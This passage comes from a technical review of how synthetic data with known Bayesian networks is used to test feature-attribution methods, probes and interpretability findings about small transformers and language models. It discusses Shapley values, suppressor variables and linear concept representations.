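A known network also lets us calculate attributions exactly. For example, if an ideal model predicts Y2 from X and Y1, its output for Y2 = + is 0.8 when X is + and 0.2 when X is −, whatever the value of Y1. When X and Y1 are both +, the output is 0.3 above the average of 0.5, and the attributions divide this 0.3 between X and Y1.

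An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its contribution to the model's output when the inputs are revealed one at a time, averaged over all orders. To calculate it, we need to decide what the model's output is when only Y1 is known. We can average over X given Y1 = +, which yields 0.68, or average over X as if it were independent of Y1, which yields 0.5.

| Treatment of the unknown input | Attribution to X | Attribution to Y1 |
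|---|---|---|
| Drawn given the known input | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Drawn independently | 0.30 | 0 |

In the first row, Y1 gets credit because it is informative about X, although the model ignores Y1. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) reports that the inventors of SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, proposed the first option but approximated it by the second to save computation. A method that returned 0.25 and 0.05 would have a total error of 0.08 against the first row and 0.10 against the second. Knowing the exact distribution removes the estimation error, but the researcher still has to choose which row to score against.

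Often the ground truth only identifies which inputs deserve credit, not how much each one deserves. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) created images of simple shapes on a noisy background, so the pixels that distinguished the classes were known, and used three scores to evaluate methods.

- Precision takes as many top-ranked pixels as there are true ones and gives the fraction that are true.
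- The earth mover's distance measures how far importance would have to move across the image to match the true pixels.
- Importance mass accuracy is the share of all importance that falls on true pixels.

The last score allows for a model that uses only some of the informative pixels, which Clark and colleagues say must count as equally correct. The drawback is that a method can get a perfect score by crediting a single informative pixel.

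The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared six methods on silhouettes of birds, including LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. LIME came last on overlap with the true importance but first on separating relevant from irrelevant locations. They explain that LIME used image segments that separate the bird from the background, so it rarely marked the background as important, but it still failed to mark the right parts of the bird.

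### Causal structure behind the data and within the model

The main objection to all these comparisons is that they score a method meant to describe the model against a network that describes the data.

Suppose X has three children, and a model has to predict the third from the first two. One model might compute the log-odds of X and derive its prediction from them. Another might store both tokens and look up the answer in a four-entry table, with 0.76 for two + children, 0.24 for two − children and 0.5 for the two mixed cases. Both models produce the same optimal outputs, but only the first represents X as an internal variable. A method that didn't find X in the second model would be right, but it would seem to have missed the most important variable if we scored it against the network.

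So even when the encoding is sound, it matters to distinguish the causal processes behind the data from the causal mechanisms within the model, as Mohammadpour and Franke do.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, argues that when an attribution disagrees with the ground truth in any test on synthetic data, the score alone does not show whether the attribution method is wrong or the model has learned something other than what the researcher intended. In one of his examples, a synthetic dataset has several clusters of points, each with its own list of important features. One cluster's list treats the horizontal coordinate as unimportant, yet the trained model's nearest decision boundary separates that cluster from its neighbours by that coordinate. Crediting the coordinate would make an attribution faithful to the model but lower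 its score.

Even the best possible predictor can have this problem, because a variable can be both useless and indispensable to it.

### Suppressor variables

Wilming and colleagues describe a target z that is either −1 or 1 and two measured inputs:

x1 = z + noise
x2 = noise

The second input, x2, is a copy of the noise in the first, x1. It contains no information about z, so a model that sees only x2 can do no better than chance. But subtracting x2 from x1 gives z exactly, so the best linear model has weights 1 and −1. An input like x2, which improves predictions without being predictive on its own, is called a suppressor variable.

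Suppose the noise is also −1 or 1 with equal probability. Then x1 is −2, 0 or 2. We can determine z when x1 is −2 or 2, but half the time x1 is 0, which gives no information about z. The best possible accuracy in predicting z is 75% with x1 alone, 50% with x2 alone and 100% with both.

In the graph, x1 is a common effect of z and the noise, so x2 becomes informative about z once x1 is known. For example, if x1 is 0 and x2 is 1, z must be −1. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also makes this point.

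In a known network, x2 can be important because it is associated with the target or because it is useful to the best predictor, and either can be true without the other.

| Input | Target | Associated with the target | Needed for the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | z | yes | yes |
| x2 (x1 also given) | z | no | yes |
| Y1 (X also given) | Y2 | yes | no |

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues for the first property, which it calls the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the target. The argument is based on how people use attributions. Suppose the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure rises with age. A good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A scientist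 who saw a high score for age and looked for a link between age and the disease would find nothing. Similarly, the weight on sex in a hiring model doesn't show by itself whether the model is exploiting a link between sex and the target or removing an irrelevant effect of sex from another input.

Many popular methods fail this requirement. Wilming and colleagues derived the methods' outputs for a version with normally distributed noise in both inputs. The best weight on x2, relative to that on x1, is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation between the two noises and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and s1 is three times s2, the weight on x2, the suppressor, is −2.4 times the weight on x1, the informative input. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all assign importance to x2 whenever c is not zero.

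Several other methods give x2 a score of exactly zero. Pattern, for example, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example with noise of −1 or 1, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The scores are 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for x2. FIRM and M-plots also give x2 zero, because they are based on the model's average output at each value of an input, and that average is the same for every value of x2. All of these methods use the distribution of the data as well as the model.

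There is an equally practical case for the second property. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to keep x2, because replacing it with an independent draw of the noise lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%. Haufe and colleagues object that common "faithfulness" scores reward methods for crediting suppressors in this way. That is a fair criticism of using these scores to judge scientific claims, but the drop in accuracy is what matters to the developer. Haufe and colleagues also accept that different users need different information and that no single explanation can serve all of them.

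Even an intervention does not settle the matter, because two ways of intervening can give different results. If x2 is the noise that goes into x1, a researcher can set x2 in the network and regenerate x1. The change then cancels, and the model's output remains z. If she instead overwrites x2 in the model's input and leaves x1 as it was, the output changes. The first intervention tests how the model behaves within its environment, while the second tests the model as a function.

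Real suppressors usually contain a little of the signal. Wilming and colleagues concede that if x2 does too, it is unclear what number to treat as its true importance.

### Taking the ground truth from the model

If the question is about the model as a function, the researcher can take the ground truth from the model itself. Akhavan Rahnama prefers tests on models simple enough to read. In logistic regression, the log-odds of the prediction are a sum with one term per feature, the feature's weight times its value. These terms can serve as the true attributions because we know exactly what the model has learned. This standard gives x2 credit, which is one of the positions in the dispute over suppressors. He also notes that success on a simple model does not guarantee success on the complicated models these methods were developed to explain.

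The 2026 framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extends the idea to neural networks. The true importance of an input component is the change in the model's output when they remove that component:

importance of j = f(x) − f(x without j)

Removing part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to it unpredictably. The training images in the dataset that they build on therefore include birds with missing parts. For tables of numbers, they restrict each feature to steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1 and lower it by a single step, so the changed input is always another valid one.

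This solves the blame problem because the ground truth describes the model, whether or not the model is accurate. Their time-series model got well under two thirds of its predictions right by the usual measures, but they still consider the evaluation valid.

On the tabular task, the ground truth is itself an attribution method: it measures how much the output changes when an input changes by 0.01. The gradient is the rate of that change, so for a smooth model the two are nearly the same up to a constant. The plain gradient reached a similarity of 0.98 with this true importance, out of a maximum of 1, while the next best of the six methods reached 0.78 and LIME only 0.56. The gradient's lead is therefore probably due more to the chosen definition than to the merits of the method. Integrated gradients scored 0.64, which may be largely because it measures something different, comparing the input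 with a baseline of zero rather than with a neighbouring value.

A second drawback is that the comparison leaves out the Bayesian network, so the framework can test whether a method describes a model correctly, but not whether the model has learned anything about the source of its data.

### Checks that connect the two

A researcher who wants to keep the known network as her standard can instead gather evidence that the model has learned it.

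**Distance from the exact conditionals.** The first thing to check is the model's output. For each input, the exact distribution of the next variable is known, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's prediction Q is from the exact distribution P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The divergence is zero only if the model's probabilities match the exact ones. After one + child, the exact probability of a second is 0.68. A model that ignored the first child and predicted 0.5 would have a divergence of 0.066, and one that treated X as certain and predicted 0.8 would have a divergence of 0.040. A model that had learned 0.70 from a slightly unrepresentative dataset would have a divergence of about 0.001.

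If the divergence is large, the model has not learned the network, so a method's failure to find the network's structure in the model is little evidence against the method. A small divergence means that poor learning can't explain the failure, but it doesn't show how the model computes its predictions, since the model with the lookup table also has a divergence of zero. Because the divergence is an average, it can also be small when the model makes large errors on rare inputs, so these are worth checking separately.

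**Untrained models.** The next check is to run the same method on a copy of the model with random weights. A probe can succeed on such a model, as the film-review demonstration with BERT showed. This is expected in the running example, because random weights usually preserve the two tokens and the log-odds are a linear function of them. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is evidence of learning. The control is less useful if the untrained copy already scores near the ceiling, because the score can then barely improve even if training has completely changed the mechanism.

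Zhang and colleagues checked for stored tokens differently. They gave a transformer sequences of random numbers from a normal distribution, then used a probe to try to recover each of the first ten numbers from the model's vector at the tenth position. The probe recovered the tenth number almost perfectly but the other nine only roughly. Probing the same vector for the sequence's mean and standard deviation worked well. These results suggest that the model kept a summary and discarded most of the details.

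A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned to compute the latent variable from tokens stored in the activations. To test for this, Jin and Rinard train a second probe on the same activations, but with labels from a world where the commands for moving, turning left and turning right have exchanged meanings. If the activations stored only the program, a probe could learn to execute it under either set of rules, and both probes would do equally well. If the probe for the true rules does better, its advantage must come from the language model.

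The comparison requires a suitable alternative. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy when the language model's training texts follow rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. With M for the true rules and M′ for the alternative, two conditions make the comparison valid:

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

Roughly, the alternative must not be harder to probe for than the original. Exchanging the meanings of commands satisfies both conditions with equality, because the two worlds differ only in which word goes with which action. Computing acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) doesn't require training a second language model, and Jin and Rinard prove that under these conditions a positive value means the language model's representations contribute to the probe's success.

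The correction is large enough to reverse the ranking of free and bound states. For states that the training data left free, a probe with two hidden layers reached about 58% raw accuracy, but its advantage over the alternative rules was only about 7 percentage points. For bound states, its raw accuracy was lower, at about 51%, but its advantage was larger, at about 15 points.

The running example allows a similar test. In the alternative world, Y1 copies X with probability 0.8 and Y2 copies the opposite of X. The log-odds of X are then the difference of the two children's contributions instead of their sum. From activations that store both tokens, a linear probe can read the sum and the difference equally well. From activations that hold only the true log-odds, it can read the sum perfectly and the difference not at all. So this test distinguishes the model that tracks X from the model with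 the lookup table, which the KL divergence could not do. (In the robot world the text and the rules determine every state. Here they do not, so the exact log-odds have to take the place of the latent value.)

**Interventions on activations.** Even if a model encodes the log-odds of X, it may not use them. To test this, a researcher can change the activations after a + child so that the probe reads −λ instead of λ, then observe the prediction for the second child. If the model derives its prediction from this quantity, the probability of + should fall from 0.68 to 0.32. The known network gives the size of the expected effect as well as its direction, which makes accidental success less likely. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the variable or the change may have produced activations that never occur in normal operation.

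### Models built to contain a known mechanism

The checks above can make it likely that a model works like the network, but they do not prove it. The alternative is to train the model to use a known mechanism. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), does this with small transformers. It assigns each step of a known algorithm to a component of the transformer. During training, it copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and trains the transformer to give the output the algorithm would give if the corresponding intermediate value had been swapped. It also penalizes any influence from components with no assigned step, to keep the transformer from computing the output elsewhere.

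The same procedure could in principle produce a transformer in which one chosen component holds the log-odds of X. If a method failed to find them there, the failure would be the method's fault, because the model would be known to represent this variable from the data's network. However, the training procedure would have put the variable there. Ordinary training on the same samples might produce the lookup table or something else, and a method that works on separated components could fail on a model that spreads the same computation over many of them.

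## Tests of what transformers represent

In the running example, ordinary training could produce a transformer that tracks the probability of X, or one that looks up its predictions in a table. Mohammadpour and Franke trained small transformers on networks of this form, examined the transformers' internal computation step by step, and found that it matched neither description exactly.

### Three networks and a gap in the training

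The training data mix three versions of the running example, each with its own symbols. An ideal predictor would arrive at the following numbers.

| p | λ | X = + after one + child | X = + after two + children | Second child + after one + child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Each training sequence contains 60 shuffled triplets, 20 from each network. The researchers fixed the number of + and − values so that their frequencies match the tables. In principle, this makes later triplets slightly predictable from earlier ones. The models probably made little use of this, since copying activations between runs had the same effect whether or not the earlier triplets matched.

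The transformers have two layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 16 numbers per token, and 4,051 parameters in total.

For each model, Mohammadpour and Franke choose one of the three networks. Whenever both of that network's children come before X, they leave X out of the training objective and hide it from the attention layers. The model is therefore never trained to infer X from two children in that network, although it is in the other two. It is still trained on the chosen network's symbols in every other order, so it can learn which ones are children and how strongly each is linked to X. They train 45 models, with 15 random starts for each choice of network.

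The held-out pairs help rule out the possibility that the model uses a lookup table. A table with a separate entry for every pair of symbols would have no entries for these pairs, so a model that handled them correctly would have to be reusing something it had learned from the other networks.

For each model, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the version whose predictions were closest to the exact conditional probabilities. This is a sensible way to find a model worth examining, but the results therefore describe each model at its best.

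On the held-out pairs, the KL divergence from the exact probabilities was about ten times the overall average, but still far below that of a random baseline. The models were especially good at predicting which variable would come next, and less good at predicting the probabilities of its values.

Their outputs were also consistent with the independences of the graph. When a model had seen X and one child, changing the child's value altered the prediction for the other child by no more than the model's usual error. Changing X altered that prediction by an average of 0.56 in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), compared with an exact value of 0.60. At p = 0.8, for example, changing X from + to − lowers the probability of a + child from 0.8 to 0.2.

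### From embeddings to a three-valued belief

A transformer begins by replacing each symbol with a learned vector, its embedding. Mohammadpour and Franke took the six embeddings of each network, subtracted their mean and split what remained into three parts:

embedding = variable part + value part + interaction

The variable part is the same for both values of a variable, and the value part is the same for all three variables. The interaction is the remainder, such as a larger difference between + and − for X than for the children.

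The variable part was by far the largest. The value part was a shift from − to + shared by X, Y1 and Y2, and nearly all of the interaction came from the difference between X and its children. So the embeddings distinguish X from its children, although nothing in the symbols does. The distinction comes from how X's values are embedded, since the variable parts alone place the three variables roughly symmetrically. The embeddings also reflect the coupling strength, since a variable's + and − symbols are furthest apart at p = 0.9 and closest at p = 0.7.

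Attention then brings information about the first symbol to the position of the second. Only one of the two attention layers does this, the first in 31 models and the second in 14. Replacing the other layer's output with its output from a different run hardly changed the predictions.

The working layer's attention depends on the symbols' positions but not their identities. Together with the residual stream, it computes something close to an average of the two symbols' vectors. The measured weights were between 0.54 and 0.57, whereas a true average would give each symbol a weight of 0.5. The arrangement of the embeddings lets this simple operation do two things that are useful for Bayesian inference.

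It identifies the missing variable. The variable parts of X, Y1 and Y2 sum to zero, because the researchers subtracted the mean. The average of any two is therefore minus one half of the third:

(Y1 + Y2) / 2 = −X / 2

After both children, the vector points directly away from X, and later parts of the model can turn this into a prediction of X. The relation was also almost exact for the held-out pairs, which explains why the models predicted the variable correctly for those pairs.

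The average also combines the evidence about X but loses some of it. If a + child moves the vector by b along the value direction and a − child moves it by −b, two + children give (b + b)/2 = b, the same as one, and two children that disagree give 0. Mohammadpour and Franke call this a ternary belief because it has only three values: positive, negative and zero. The exact log-odds have five values: 0, ±λ and ±2λ.

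At this point the model represents two agreeing children exactly as it represents one, but someone who probed the vector could easily miss this loss. At p = 0.8, a linear probe with access only to the three-valued belief would still reach an R² of about 0.89 against the exact log-odds, over all positions where X has not yet appeared.

### How normalization counts the children

The number of children comes in at the last step before the output. There the model applies LayerNorm, a standard operation that subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. (It then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry.) Up to a constant, the log-odds of X in the output are

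(component of the vector in the direction of X's log-odds) / σ

A smaller σ therefore makes the model's predictions more confident. The vector's σ is smaller after two children than after one, because the average of two variable parts is shorter than either of them. If the three variable parts were equally long and made up nearly the whole vector, σ would halve after the second child and the log-odds would double from λ to 2λ, as Bayes' rule requires. If the children disagree, the numerator is zero, so a smaller σ makes no difference.

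In the trained models, the vector also contains other things, so it shrinks by less than half. Mohammadpour and Franke found that normalization still accounts for most of the increase in the log-odds, and that other components account for the rest. They call the effect the accumulation gain.

No part of this computation adds one child's log-odds to the other's, although the textbook formula would lead one to expect it. A researcher who looked for such an addition would wrongly conclude that the model does not combine the evidence.

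The same mechanism explains the errors on the held-out pairs. In the held-out network, the log-odds were correct after one child but fell short of 2λ after two agreeing children, because the vector had not shrunk enough. σ², which is one of the quantities that determine the log-odds, dropped only 67% as much as in the other networks. The researchers traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the outputs of different components, with no single pair responsible.

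The models drew the right conclusion about X from pairs they had never trained on, but with too little confidence. For example, if the log-odds were 1.7λ, the probability at p = 0.8 would be 0.91 instead of 0.94. The most likely explanation is a shared mechanism that works best on the networks it was tuned on during training. A lookup table would not explain the correct conclusion, and a fully general rule would have given the right confidence.

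### Moving the parent and its sibling together

Mohammadpour and Franke tested whether the predictions depend on the three-valued belief by adding multiples of its unit b to the vector after attention and observing the output.

Their test is stricter than checking that the prediction of X changes. If the model has seen only Y1, both X and Y2 are still to come, and a belief about X has consequences for both. In a common-cause network the two probabilities must satisfy

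2P(Y2 = +) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(X = +) − 1)

After one + child at p = 0.8, the probability that X = + is 0.8 and the probability that Y2 = + is 0.68, so both sides of the equation equal 0.36. Suppose the researcher then adds one more unit of positive belief, as if another + child had appeared. The probability for X should rise to 0.94 and the probability for Y2 to about 0.76. A direction that affected only the symbols for X would leave Y2 at 0.68 and fail the test.

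X and Y2 moved together as the equation requires across the range of changes tested. A one-unit change shifted the log-odds of X by slightly less than λ after one child and by more after two, and the ratio between these shifts matched the accumulation gain. X and Y2 agreed most closely in the network with p = 0.9. Mohammadpour and Franke conclude from this that the direction works as a Bayesian latent variable, and the test supports that conclusion for these models.

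The paper's summary of the mechanism is simpler than the behaviour it describes. It makes the log-odds of X and Y2 both proportional to the belief, but under Bayes' rule the log-odds of Y2 level off, because no amount of evidence about X can make a + child more probable than p. At p = 0.8, doubling the belief held after one child would raise the probability that Y2 is + to 0.82 under the proportional formula, but only to 0.76 under Bayes' rule. If the models followed the exact curve well beyond one unit, some later component must make the log-odds of Y2 level off, and the summary omits it.

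Part of the finding would also appear in any accurate model, even one that works like a lookup table. X is one of the symbols the model has to predict, so its log-odds can be read linearly from the final vector. The results on held-out pairs and the joint movement of X and Y2 are better evidence, because a model could predict the training data accurately without showing either.

The embeddings single out the variable that screens off the other two. This does not show that the models represent X as a cause, because a chain could have generated the same data. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge this limit. They also caution that the results do not transfer directly to large models, and they suggest studying variables that the model never observes.

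### Concepts without a token of their own

Most of the variables that interest interpretability researchers, such as the sentiment of a text, are of this last kind. A language model never has to predict "sentiment = +", but researchers often find that such a variable corresponds to a direction in the model's vectors. For example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

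In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain why language models represent concepts linearly. They use a model of text in which binary concepts, which may depend on each other, determine the next token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, which the next token, "king" or "queen", reveals. They assume that a token always reveals the values of all concepts. The predictor assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f · g).

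In this setting, a concept has a linear representation if changing its value moves g in the same direction whatever the values of the other concepts. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons to expect linear representations.

One argument starts from the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen", which equals f · (g(king) − g(queen)), where f is the context vector. If gender is independent of all other concepts, this ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" in every context that leaves gender open. The two difference vectors then have the same product with all of these context vectors, so they must be parallel, apart from any components orthogonal to those context vectors. Independence is a strong assumption, and it fails in the running example, where the log-odds of Y2 depend on X.

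The other reason is the training process. If a context fixes gender as male, the probability of "queen" should be zero. The exponential function never reaches zero, so gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error) keeps pushing the vectors further apart. For a simplified version of this problem, with starting vectors that are orthogonal and equally long, Jiang and colleagues prove without assuming independence that all difference vectors for a concept end up pointing in the same direction.

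One test of the theory used random directed graphs with three to seven binary variables and conditional probabilities drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7. Some of the variables in each sample were masked, and a model was trained to predict the complete combination of values. The model was a pair of lookup tables rather than a transformer, with a free vector for each context and each combination. This is about the simplest model that could show the effect.

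For each concept, the average cosine similarity between its difference vectors, which is 1 if they all point the same way, was between 0.972 and 0.997 for the token vectors and between 0.971 and 0.985 for the context vectors. Since the variables in these graphs were generally dependent, independence cannot fully explain this alignment, and the training process becomes the more plausible explanation.

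The result was less robust when some combinations of values could not occur, as surely happens in real text. With 12 variables, the similarity was 0.896 for tokens but only 0.551 for contexts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training was insufficient for a problem of this size, or that the additional zero probabilities disturbed the alignment.

By one of the paper's theorems, two concepts that the graph separates should have orthogonal directions under suitable conditions. But in the simulations, the directions of different concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not the graph separated them, as long as the model's vectors had enough dimensions. Orthogonal directions are therefore poor evidence that two concepts are independent.

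Jiang and colleagues also looked for the predicted alignment between contexts and tokens in LLaMA-2, a large language model. For pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, the average similarity was 0.042 when context and token matched and 0.011 when they did not. The difference is in the predicted direction, but both values are far below the 0.98 found in the simulations, so the paper's phrase "strongly validate" overstates the result.

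### Representations as log posteriors

A common direction still leaves open what a position along it means. Liu and colleagues, in the 2025 paper whose binary encoding the section on forward sampling described, propose an answer. They argue that a model's final vector f(x) for a context x is approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log P(c | x)] + b

where the bracket is a list with one log posterior for every combination c of concept values, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. With five binary concepts, the list has 32 entries.

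The derivation compares two expressions for the probability of the next token. The model computes it from products of vectors, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues, while the true distribution averages P(token | c) over the posterior of the concepts c. If the model predicts perfectly, the two are equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for a reference token gives one linear equation in f(x) for each remaining token. With enough different tokens, these equations can be solved for f(x). The solution is the formula above plus an error term.

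The error is supposed to be small under several conditions. The context and the next token must together nearly determine the concepts. A single token must carry little information about the concepts, so that the posteriors given two different tokens are close. Changing the token must also make little difference to the posterior when the context is known. Liu and colleagues regard these conditions as mild. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they do not assume that the text always reveals the concepts exactly.

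The running example suggests that the conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose X is latent and has many children, and a model predicts each child from the earlier ones at p = 0.8.

| + children so far | Log-odds of X | Exact log-odds of another + child | Proportional to the log-odds of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 1.33 | 2.26 |

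The exact values in the third column cannot exceed 1.39, while the last column grows without limit. Since the output layer computes the third column linearly from f(x), f(x) cannot be a linear function of the log posteriors here. Adding log P(X = +) and log P(X = −) with unequal weights does not help, because the result must be symmetric in + and −. The example violates the condition on single tokens, because a + child and a − child lead to very different posteriors for X. With p close to 0.5 it would satisfy that condition, but the exact log-odds would still level off. The formula is therefore at best an approximation, and simulations are needed to measure its accuracy.

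Liu and colleagues only partly tested the formula in their simulations. They trained a linear classifier to tell apart the representations of inputs that differ in a single latent variable, and it worked for sparse and dense random graphs and for different numbers of variables. The formula implies this result, but the classifier would also work if the representations contained the latent values in any linearly readable form. A more direct test would compute the exact log posteriors from the known network and measure how much of the variation in f(x) a linear function of them explains.

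### Ten dimensions instead of 32

The number of combinations doubles with each added binary concept, so a list with one entry per combination quickly becomes unmanageable. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, claims that the list can be much shorter. According to its theorem, f(x) is approximately a linear mixture of the log posteriors of the individual concepts. For five binary concepts, there are ten such log posteriors, two per concept.

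The additional step requires the context to almost determine the concepts. The joint posterior is then close to the product of the individual posteriors, because hardly any shared uncertainty remains. (Other researchers call such a representation factored.) Without near certainty, the step fails. For example, after a + child at p = 0.8, X and Y2 are both + with probability 0.64, but the product of their separate probabilities is 0.8 × 0.68 = 0.54.

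The test in *Concept Component Analysis* uses five binary latent variables with table entries between 0.2 and 0.8 and the same shuffled binary encoding as before. The expected number of arrows was ten, the maximum for five variables, so every graph must have been complete, and only the tables can have differed in a meaningful way. A linear probe recovered the latent values from the model's ten-dimensional representation with an accuracy of 0.923. The paper concludes that the 32 dimensions of the earlier theory are unnecessary.

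The accuracy of 0.923 is high, but it does not decide between the two theories. A linear probe could perfectly read five binary values stored in five dimensions, one for each, even if the representation contained no log posteriors. The earlier theorem, as Liu and colleagues state it, also allows the matrix A to map the 32 log posteriors to a vector of any length, so a ten-dimensional representation is compatible with both theories. The accuracy would also be more informative if compared with that for an untrained model.

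*Concept Component Analysis* is also the name of a method (ConCA) for unmixing a representation into individual concepts without labels. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but has no nonlinear activation function in its encoder. Its features are meant to be log posteriors, and a log posterior of zero means that the value is certain. Pushing the features toward zero would therefore push the probabilities toward one, so ConCA applies its sparsity penalty to approximations of the probabilities instead.

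On the simulated data, the features found by ConCA had an average correlation of 0.813 with the output of a supervised linear probe, compared with 0.635 for a sparse autoencoder. The known network could have supplied the exact posterior as the target instead. The comparison therefore shows that ConCA agrees better with linear probes, which may themselves have errors. According to the paper, its theorem covers representations only up to a linear mixture, and guaranteeing that each concept is recovered separately would need further assumptions.

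To test whether real models meet the condition of near certainty, the paper uses probes on three Pythia language models to estimate how much uncertainty about each of 27 concepts, such as singular or plural, remains once the representation is known. The estimates are typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits for the smallest model and mostly below 0.15 for the larger two. In the running example at p = 0.8, the uncertainty about X is 0.72 bits after observing one child, 0.32 after two that agree and 1 bit after two that disagree. The theorem thus applies best to concepts that the text makes obvious and offers little guidance on cases like those of Mohammadpour and Franke, where the context leaves real doubt.

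### When the graph itself has to be inferred

These experiments all tested whether a model represents the variables of a network. Other researchers have asked whether it also finds the directed edges between those variables.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, study sequences in which each position has a fixed parent among the earlier positions. Each token depends on its parent token through a table of probabilities that changes from one sequence to the next. To predict well, a model has to learn the graph during training and estimate the table from the current sequence. They prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer solves the task by encoding the graph in the first attention layer, where each position attends to its parent. The second layer can then attend to earlier tokens whose parents had the same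 value as the current token.

The proof depends on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Early in training, the update to the attention between two positions reflects the mutual information of their tokens, and a token's parent is at least as informative about it as any more distant ancestor. The parent is also more informative in the running example with the symbols in the order X, Y1, Y2. At p = 0.8, Y2 shares 0.28 bits of mutual information with X and only 0.10 with Y1, so attention from Y2 would settle on X, its true parent.

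Mohammadpour and Franke criticize this design, among others, for tying the causal graph to token positions, so that attention matches the graph by construction. The criticism does not undermine the proof, since it is not obvious in advance that gradient descent would pick out the parent from several correlated tokens. It is, however, a reason not to treat attention maps as a general method for recovering graphs.

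Their own transformers are the counterexample. Each variable can appear at any position, and the working attention layer has the same pattern whatever the symbols are. A map of this attention would not show Y1 ← X → Y2, although the models' outputs satisfy its independences. The information about the variables' roles is in the embeddings.

In *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks*, Cao and colleagues (2025) study how transformers estimate conditional probability tables. Their model receives independent samples from a Bayesian network as context and generates a new one. The natural solution is maximum likelihood estimation, which for these tables means counting. If X is + in 30 of the samples and Y1 is + in 24 of those, the estimated probability that Y1 is + given that X is + is 0.8. They prove that a simple transformer can estimate the tables this way and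 then generate a sample variable by variable, and they report that trained models do this in practice. But the proof shows only that such a transformer exists. A trained model could produce the same outputs through a different computation, so its internal computation would need a separate test.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) ran a test of this kind on linear Gaussian causal models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise. The weights replace the probability tables, and a weight of zero means there is no arrow. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a GPT-style transformer by next-token prediction on data from many such models and on counterfactual questions about some of them. The transformer then answered counterfactual questions about causal models for which it had seen only interventional data. It must therefore have combined what it had learned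 about each model with a general procedure for answering such questions.

They could also decode the weights of a causal model from the residual stream. When they altered the activations to make the decoded weights match a different causal model, the transformer's answers changed as expected from the new weights. This is the same kind of evidence as the joint movement of X and Y2, but it concerns the arrows as well as the value of a single variable. The stronger claim is possible because these training data include interventions, unlike the triplets of Mohammadpour and Franke.

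## Tests of explanation methods, sparse autoencoders and concept-based models

Mohammadpour and Franke could follow their transformers' computation step by step because the models have only about 4,000 parameters. Most models are too large for that, so people usually study them with methods that return simpler outputs, such as a score for each input or a list of named concepts. Researchers can use known distributions to check these outputs too, but the tests differ in what counts as the right answer.

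### Exact Shapley values

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets for testing feature attributions. In their main experiments, the features follow a multivariate normal distribution in which each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The label is a function of the features. A simple Bayesian network would produce the same features, although they did not use one. It would have a hidden common cause with one child per feature, each equal to √ρ times the cause plus independent noise. ρ therefore sets the correlation between children, as p does in the running example, where the correlation between the two children is (2p − 1)², or 0.36 at p = 0.8.

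We can also calculate Shapley values for normally distributed features, instead of the two binary inputs used earlier. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and a model's output is 2x1 + x2. We want to explain the output for x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 1, which is 2.2.

- If we know neither feature, the expected output is 0.
- If we know only x1, we expect x2 to be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the output to be 1.74.
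- If we know only x2, we expect x1 to be 0.9 and the output to be 2.8.

Learning x1 first adds 1.74 to the expected output, and learning it second subtracts 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.57. Learning x2 adds 2.8 if it comes first and 0.46 if it comes second, so its value is 1.63. The two values add up to 2.2, the total change in the expected output from learning both variables.

With D features, the general formula is

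v_i = Σ [|S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D!] × (E[f | S and i known] − E[f | S known])

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

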